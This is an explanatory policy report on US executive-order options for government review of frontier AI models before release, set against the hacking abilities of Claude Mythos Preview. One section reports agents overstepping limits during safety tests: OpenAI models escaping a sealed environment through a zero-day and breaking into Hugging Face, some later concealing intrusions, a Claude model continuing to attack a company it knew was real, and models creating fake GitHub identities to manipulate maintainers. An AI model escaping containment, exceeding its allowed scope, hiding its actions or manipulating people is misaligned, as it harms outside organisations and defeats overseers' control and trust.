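# Executive-order options for government oversight of the most capable AI models

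## How AI hacking ability led the White House to consider oversight

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and US law has never required these companies to ask permission before releasing one. In spring 2026 the administration, which had spent its first year removing AI rules, began to consider whether the government should examine new models before their public release. The specific reason was that some models had become so good at breaking into software that officials feared attacks on banks, utilities and government networks once anyone could use the models.

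Most of the discussion was about an executive order, a written directive from the president to federal agencies. An order can be issued quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, but any later president can revoke it. It binds agencies within existing law and creates no new powers, so an agency can compel a private company only where a statute already allows it.

The few agencies that recur throughout the dispute get their present roles largely from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up voluntary early government access to new models. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the order agency by agency.

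- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects classified networks. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the order's label for those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding security directives to other agencies.
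- The Treasury runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under agreements with their developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls and decides which technology needs a licence before it goes to foreigners.

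In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) found it unclear why the Treasury, a finance ministry, should lead a cybersecurity effort. They suggested that the reason may be the large role Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken on in AI policy.

### The administration's position before May 2026

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. In its July 2025 action plan, the White House treated AI as a race with China and told agencies to remove rules that might slow American companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration judged too burdensome.

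A set of proposals for Congress followed in March 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarised them in June, listing child protection, support for creators, free speech, innovation and workforce training. It did not mention testing frontier models.

This record also included some support for testing. The July 2025 plan asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and early in 2026, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount, Commerce announced agreements with leading developers for CAISI to do so before release. The government was also becoming a large customer. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks. Officials therefore already saw some models early, but they had no settled procedure for deciding which models to look at, for how long, and what to do with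 the results.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic built it as a general-purpose language model, not as a hacking tool. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown ("zero-day") vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

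A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is working code that uses it to crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. The jump in ability was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits and had succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten separate, fully patched targets.

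To hunt for bugs, the researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work unaided. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. It finished with either nothing or a bug report and a demonstration exploit. Another copy of the model then assessed whether the report was real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine, plus several dozen other findings. The user's skill mattered little. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

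These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so outside tests are especially important. The British government's AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended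 system.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded that trend.

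Some experts thought the excitement was overdone. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the launch a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are evidence against his claim about other models. Epoch combined several hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders could not check most of the flaws Anthropic said it had found. For policy, though, the ranking matters less than the size of the gap, because a rule aimed at one unusually cautious company would have been inadequate if a competitor was only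 months behind.

### One skill, two uses

Anthropic did not train the model to attack systems. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The same skills serve both purposes because defenders and attackers do mostly the same work. Both have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and show how serious it is, and a working exploit is the most convincing demonstration. Only the last step differs, when the defender writes a patch (a corrected piece of code) and the attacker uses the exploit.

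Who benefits therefore depends on timing. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. Fuzzers also caused alarm at first because people feared they would help attackers, but they are now a standard part of securing software. The researchers worry about the period before defenders gain the advantage.

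Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress update on *Project Glasswing* (2026).

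Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The shortfall was partly because the customary 90 days for fixing a reported flaw had not yet run out, but Anthropic conceded that it was also adding work to an overloaded system. It continued to withhold the model from the public because, it said, no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected several other companies to have equally capable models soon.

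That last expectation made a company's release decision a question for the government. Anthropic could choose its own partners and waiting period, but it could not make a rival wait.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

The spring debate was about people who might misuse a model. In July it emerged that models running as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, had broken into real organisations during safety tests.

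Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was the first victim to come forward. An unknown AI agent had got in through a malicious dataset, gained higher privileges and moved through the company's internal systems, performing tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. The models had escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a zero-day flaw. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this was their second escape, and OpenAI's staff did not notice it until Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

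Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of Claude models getting into the systems of real organisations. It described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that ran the test environments.

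Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and kept going after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

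More disclosures followed. Meta reported a case much like that of Opus 4.7. In both, a test that Irregular helped to run led to a break-in at a real company with the fictional target's name. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that models in tests at Britain's AI Security Institute had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there. On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account of agents that had broken into the company's own systems and in some cases tried to conceal it (covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described agents that had interacted with the systems of three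 federal bodies.

The OpenAI case is more alarming because its models found a new flaw and broke out, whereas Anthropic's models used an opening that someone had left, mostly with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. But both cases raise a problem for any review before release. Some of the models involved were still unreleased, and the damage happened while their developers were finding out what they could do. A government check in the last weeks before launch would have come too late.

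Trump did not change course after the incidents. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 September that he dismissed doomsday warnings and put the US lead over China first.

### April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 21 May: The White House calls off the signing of the May draft, an order that would have asked developers for up to 90 days of early access.
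- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a window of up to 30 days, less than two weeks after the postponement, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, noted. Anthropic widens access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the same day.
- 12 June: In the June directive, the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
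- 21 July to 26 August: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins by their models.
- August: Agencies finalise the August framework, the voluntary testing arrangement that Executive Order 14409 required. Late in the month, news reports describe a further unsigned order, the self-regulatory draft, as stalled.
- 29 September: Technology executives sign the September accord, a voluntary safety pledge, at the White House. Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are among those who meet Trump, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, a change that Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported.
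- 6 October: Anthropic opens its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its vetting, in three tiers of access.
- Mid-November: Trump's AI task force discusses getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reported.
- December: The federal law that supports the sharing of information about cyberattacks is due to expire.

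### Five positions

The people involved in these events hold five main positions on what the government should do. Opponents of any standing review argue that even a voluntary process would become a licensing system and make the United States lose its lead over China. Supporters of voluntary early access want developers to show their most capable models to the government and selected defenders shortly before release, without giving officials the power to block it. Others favour a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a federal agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for securities brokers. Advocates of export controls would restrict access to dangerous models through the Commerce Department's existing authority over what foreigners may receive. A fifth group, including the former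 Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies who wrote to the president in May, would require developers to submit advanced models for testing. The strictest version of this proposal would forbid release until the government approves.

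## The case against government review before release

Opponents of standing review argue that American companies took the lead in AI without needing anyone's approval to release their models, and that the government should not put that lead at risk. They want the government to repair its own networks and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but to let developers decide when to release their models. In May 2026 they stopped an order that its drafters had taken care to make voluntary.

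### The May draft

Gizmodo printed the leaked text in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Most of it concerned the government's own defences. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies and the Treasury the same time to set up its clearinghouse. Another section made AI-assisted computer crime a priority for the attorney general.

The dispute was over Section 3, which gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability for setting the NSA's threshold, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 90 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get it early. The section ended by stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting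 requirement".

The order's text set the 90 days before release to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. A bank or hospital wanting early access might therefore have had to wait three months after the government got the model. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also asked whether the window would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

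### How the signing fell through

Officials had known about Mythos since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which cited Politico. They met with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a senior official said that all the companies had agreed to abide by the arrangement. But *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that while OpenAI backed the outline of the order, other industry officials pressed the White House to cut the 90 days to 14.

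According to Cai and colleagues, David Sacks told Trump in a call on the morning of Thursday 21 May that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The order was due to be signed that afternoon, and the White House had invited the leaders of five companies the day before. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to say that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, and he called Trump the next morning without telling the staff. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already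 in the air.

Accounts differ on who else intervened. Axios reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk and Meta both said those conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Some officials also attributed the delay to the short notice, which kept several chief executives from coming. Trump's own explanation was that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

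Within the government, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted the order signed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael thought it too weak. Opponents included officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that several of the largest AI companies had told officials they could not put off a framework forever, and that Trump approved the order once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Aides changed little else of substance. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window. He and Ryan Baasch of the National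 Economic Council also pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing, although the May draft already contained it word for word.

### Delay and the race with China

The length of the window mattered to companies because they release models often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who on balance welcomed the signed order, wrote in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* (2026) that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A developer could have a successor ready before the government had finished reviewing the original model.

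How far a three-month review would set a developer back depends on what the developer does in the meantime. If it keeps training new models while officials test the last one, each release comes three months later than it otherwise would. The delay grows with each model only if the company needs the revenue or user feedback from one model to build the next. Companies would also worry about domestic rivals, because a lab that takes part in a voluntary review releases its model later than one that stays out.

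In June Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases. If he is right, the argument that review delays releases is weak against Executive Order 14409. Researchers could check by comparing the time between the end of training and release before and after the order, at companies that take part and companies that do not. The effect on the American lead is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what the lead would have been without review.

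Sacks also argued on his podcast that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That was true of Mythos in May, but each company chose whether to withhold its models, and by mid-June Anthropic had released another frontier model, Fable, to the public.

He expected the real danger to come from abroad. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes his prediction that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking ability within six months, which he thought made it urgent to harden American systems. That period ended around November 2026, and evaluators could test the prediction by running Chinese models on the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute used for Mythos. The prediction is an awkward argument against the May draft, which was mostly about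 hardening American systems. If attackers were six months from having such tools, defenders had even more need for early access. The prediction is a clearer argument against the 90-day window, which could have taken up half of those six months before trusted partners saw a model.

### The Hoover critique

In *The White House Unblocks AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), Steven Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution called the signed order an improvement on the May draft. But Koonin, a former undersecretary of energy for science, said the thinking behind the order still confused regulating how people use AI with controlling how it is developed. He accepts rules on use, for instance in hiring or medical devices. He thinks attempts to control the development of more capable models will fail, for three reasons.

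- **Verification.** Weapons inspectors have something physical to inspect. An AI lab gives off no radiation and handles no controlled materials, and anyone who has a model can copy it in seconds.
- **Self-interest.** Countries revised their climate commitments when the costs became too high, and Koonin expects the same of any agreement on AI. Limits that bind American labs while China ignores them would be "a strategic abdication".
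- **Breadth of benefits.** Arms control asks countries to give up weapons, but limits on AI would ask them to give up better cancer diagnosis, drug discovery and weather forecasts. Few politicians could survive opposing the doctors and farmers who want these things.

These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty or a cap on development would work. They apply less to a review before release, which doesn't limit what a company builds or how fast. Verification is also easier here than Koonin's comparison suggests, because officials know which few American companies build frontier models and already test some of them by agreement. Koonin approves of voluntary sharing with government evaluators. He also praises Trump for pulling the May draft, but the main difference between that draft and the signed order was 90 days versus 30, and none of his three reasons explains why the longer period would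 be a mistake and the shorter one acceptable. His best point is that no order signed in Washington binds foreign state programmes or open-source researchers abroad, so a review can at most gain time.

### From voluntary review to licensing

Sacks also feared that a voluntary process would become compulsory. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had added to that fear about three weeks before the planned signing by comparing the framework to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

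Voluntary review could become mandatory in practice without a change in the text. Once agencies have a benchmark, a threshold and staff to run reviews, a company that declines to take part looks reckless and may lose federal contracts. Officials can then ask for more time or for changes to the model, and the company has little choice but to agree. The May draft's sentence against licensing offers limited protection, because it only restricts how people may read that one section, and the draft elsewhere preserved every power that agencies already had under other laws.

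Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made this case against the signed order in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Ball thought the order was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" for a benefit its supporters could barely explain, since it was unclear what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Sacks, by then defending the order, replied that it forbade licensing and that Trump would not allow it, though his assurance about Trump does not cover whoever takes office in 2029.

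But stopping the order and leaving no framework in place in May 2026 would not have prevented licensing later either. As Mowshowitz points out, a president who wants to go further can always issue another order.

Of the objections, the claim that review would become de facto licensing is the most clearly testable. If it is wrong, a developer should be able to decline a review, or release a model after the review window closes even if officials object, without penalty. Within weeks of the June directive, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, that a de facto licensing regime already existed.

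### Secret tests and chosen partners

Because most staff at AI labs have no security clearance, a classified threshold may leave researchers unsure whether the model they are training is subject to review, as Ball noted. Officials who help choose the trusted partners also influence which firms can repair their systems first and which security companies can work with the newest models.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, found two gaps in the signed order that make this worse. The government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving its views on which partners may receive the model after the 30 days. Either gap could let officials "pick winners and losers", he wrote. Just Security raised the possibility that a model might stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely and never reach the public. Ball had a similar worry about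 civil liberties. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to ‘Very Scary Outcomes’* (2026) quotes him, by then an OpenAI hire, on "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated".

Outsiders would find favouritism hard to prove or disprove because they would need to compare the chosen partners with the selection criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. But better design could remove much of the problem. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA keep its test questions secret but let anyone submit a model, with the civilian CAISI at the centre of the process. This would answer the complaint about secrecy while keeping review.

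### How many models would be under review at once

Chilson also doubted that the government could keep up. He pointed out that companies released six models in one recent three-month period. At that rate, about one model every 15 days, reviewers would have an average of six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30 days.

| Length of review | Under review at once if all six models are covered | If only two of the six are covered |
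|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6 | 2 |
| 30 days | 2 | 0.7 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The calculation assumes that companies keep releasing models at this pace, that every developer takes part, that every review lasts the full period and that no review has to wait for staff. Its results are also averages, so if all six models arrived in the same week, reviewers would have six at once even with a 30-day limit.

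The number of models reviewed matters as much as the length of each review. Sacks said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to routine updates. Reviewing two models out of six, rather than all six, would cut the load by two-thirds.

A shorter window does not reduce the total work, however, because reviewers still have six models to examine every 90 days. If a proper examination takes one team 30 days, two teams can keep up under either limit. If it takes one team 90 days, a 30-day limit forces the government to put three times as many people on each model or do a shallower check. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 therefore addressed the companies' complaint about delay but did little to resolve Chilson's complaint about capacity.

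Agencies' capacity to review models is easy to check if they publish how many reviews they finish, how long each takes and how many people work on it. By May, CAISI had reported 40 pre-release evaluations, according to Görgen, so the government already had some capacity. That number does not show how thorough the evaluations were, and Görgen also describes a struggle in which intelligence agencies were taking the work away from CAISI.

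### What happens without an order

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that most of these drawbacks are real. They grant that 90 days is a long time in a fast race, that a secret benchmark lets officials favour particular firms, and that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one. But they think having no review process would be worse. Large companies may hesitate to adopt new models if they cannot tell how risky they are. If a serious AI-enabled attack comes, a White House with no process in place will improvise one under pressure and probably overreach.

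They also deny that cancelling the order kept the government out. They say officials would still get access through back channels, on terms set case by case, which Ball has called "opaque and essentially lawless". On 30 April, three weeks before the planned signing, the administration had already blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing with no order on frontier models in force (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*).

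This weakens the case for no standing process, because it shows that officials may intervene anyway. Two of the sharpest critics of the signed order do not defend the informal system. Ball wants Congress to pass a federal law on frontier models. Chilson conceded that informal access "may already be vulnerable to arbitrary application" and that the order, despite its gaps, might be an improvement.

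## The case for voluntary early access

Executive Order 14409 offered developers a voluntary written procedure in place of this informal access. Supporters think it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a powerful new model. They also like that officials learn about such models in advance without gaining a veto over their release.

### What agencies must do

The order's firm obligations fall on the government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, set a 30-day deadline for most of the duties in Section 2. The Department of War and the committee that oversees security for classified systems had to prioritise defending their own networks. CISA had to issue directives to civilian agencies, expand programmes that offer AI-based defensive tools, and help others get such tools, including state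 and local governments and operators of essential services such as small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. Where appropriate, the tools may include covered frontier models.

Section 2 also directed the Treasury to form its clearinghouse for software flaws, the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for flaw-detecting AI tools, and the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The order provided no new money.

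Section 4 makes it a priority for the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crime and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These laws work well against a criminal who sends an AI agent into a bank's network, but they are a poor fit for the break-ins by test agents that companies disclosed in July. This is because the main computer-intrusion statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and the developers had not meant their agents to attack anyone.

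### How the voluntary review works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a review process. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

The director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other Department of War officials, the cyber director, the science adviser and CISA. The Commerce Department already tests frontier models and helps to design the process, but the director does not have to consult it on which models are covered.

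Section 3(b) keeps the May draft's three optional steps. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it (now for up to 30 days), and help choose the trusted partners.

Those 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, but many descriptions wrongly put them just before public release, as many did with the May draft. The introduction to *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes this mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, gives the correct timing.

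To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer is about to finish a model called Heron. The dates below are invented, and only the 30-day limit comes from the order.

| Date | Step | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | Yes |
| 25 August | The NSA decides that it is | No, but the decision alone does not oblige the developer to do anything |
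| 1 September | The government gets access for 30 days | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| September | The developer and officials choose trusted partners | Yes |
| 1 October | The trusted partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems | Yes |
| 12 November | The developer releases Heron to the public | Yes, it can launch sooner, later or never |

In this example the public gets Heron 72 days after the government does, even though the order's limit is 30. The developer could also release Heron to its partners and the public on the same day, which would give hospitals and banks no head start. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' period, when most of the repair work outside government would happen.

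Section 3(c), like the May draft, disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could not sue under the order if officials leaked its model or kept it longer than 30 days, so it would have to rely on the terms it negotiated before handing the model over.

### Changes from the May draft

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the signed order with the draft that Trump had refused to sign in May and found two notable differences, both in Section 3.

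| | May draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's part in the consultation | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |

The second change gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal role, but the director of NIST already worked under him. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have prevailed on the delay but lost overall when "practically the same document was signed anyway".

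### The CAISI agreements

When Trump signed the order, CAISI had held testing agreements with developers for almost two years. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

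On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its national security testing agreements (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta had still not joined in late June, when the White House publicly pressed it to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

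Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards. The public version of a model usually refuses to write an attack, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. With the safeguards off, evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the May agreements allow testing in classified settings.

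In some ways these agreements go further than the order. They cover models both before and after release, and NIST's web page for the renamed CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists biological and chemical weapons among its concerns as well as hacking. The order added a formal label for the most dangerous models, a leading role for the NSA, and a route for getting those models to defenders.

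It also created a second government tester of models' hacking ability. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that companies might not know which agency to work with on what. NIST's page now lists CAISI as the lead on unclassified evaluations, which leaves the classified ones to the NSA. But CAISI still covers cybersecurity, so a developer may have to deal with both agencies.

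According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The move could improve coordination, since the NSA must consult both men about covered models, but it would also put the testers closer to political appointees. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. CAISI's publications had been one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what government testers were finding, because the NSA's benchmark is classified.

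### Time for defenders to patch

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the order as an attempt to create a "window of opportunity" when only defenders have the best tools (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). During that window, trusted partners would find and patch flaws in their own software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, so an attacker who later got the same model would have fewer flaws to exploit.

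Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects this to hurt ransomware gangs most, because they depend on easy victims and slow repairs. She thinks it will hurt China, Russia, North Korea and Iran less, since their hackers work differently and can use openly available models.

Ferren supports the order as a first step but doubts that defenders can move fast enough. He writes that finding flaws is often the easy part, and that many school districts and water plants are in more danger from poor basic security than from anything an AI model might discover. Repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, which supports his doubt about defenders' speed.

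The clearinghouse is the order's main answer to this problem. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and reported that it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws from across industries. It is also supposed to stop companies and agencies from scanning the same software twice. But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out, and officials had not disclosed who would run it day to day or how they would protect its data. A central list of serious, unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

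Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council found the new body puzzling because the government already had a National Vulnerability Database, which was short of money and had a historically high backlog. CISA and NIST had been duplicating each other's work on vulnerabilities, and she expected a third agency without extra resources to add to the confusion. Ferren suggests the Treasury was chosen because it may be one of the few places with capacity left after the administration's deep cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce.

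Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because overloaded maintainers need a ranked list more than additional reports.

Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council asks whether 30 days is long enough, given that Washington took about two months to respond to Mythos. This is a fair worry for the government's own networks. But banks and hospitals would patch their systems after the government's 30 days, in the partners' period that the order leaves open. Extending that period would help them more than a longer government review, but it would also give rivals more time to catch up. Ferren notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning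 about flaws with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### What the government learns and what companies keep

Early access also lets officials see what is coming. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, argues that the government cannot assess the labs' newest models on its own, because only the labs can see what those models do. He thinks each side would correct the other's mistakes. In his view, the labs see existential risk everywhere but lack the experience to judge which threats matter, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell a new threat from a familiar one.

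The NSA would also learn things useful for attack. Roberts expects its tests to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage over time, because they would show how capable frontier models are as hacking tools. This advantage comes with a risk for developers and software makers. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" restrictions on use, but it does not require officials to report the flaws they find using a model to the clearinghouse or to the software's maker. Whether the NSA may keep some flaws secret for its own operations would depend on the terms each developer negotiates and on the government's other disclosure rules.

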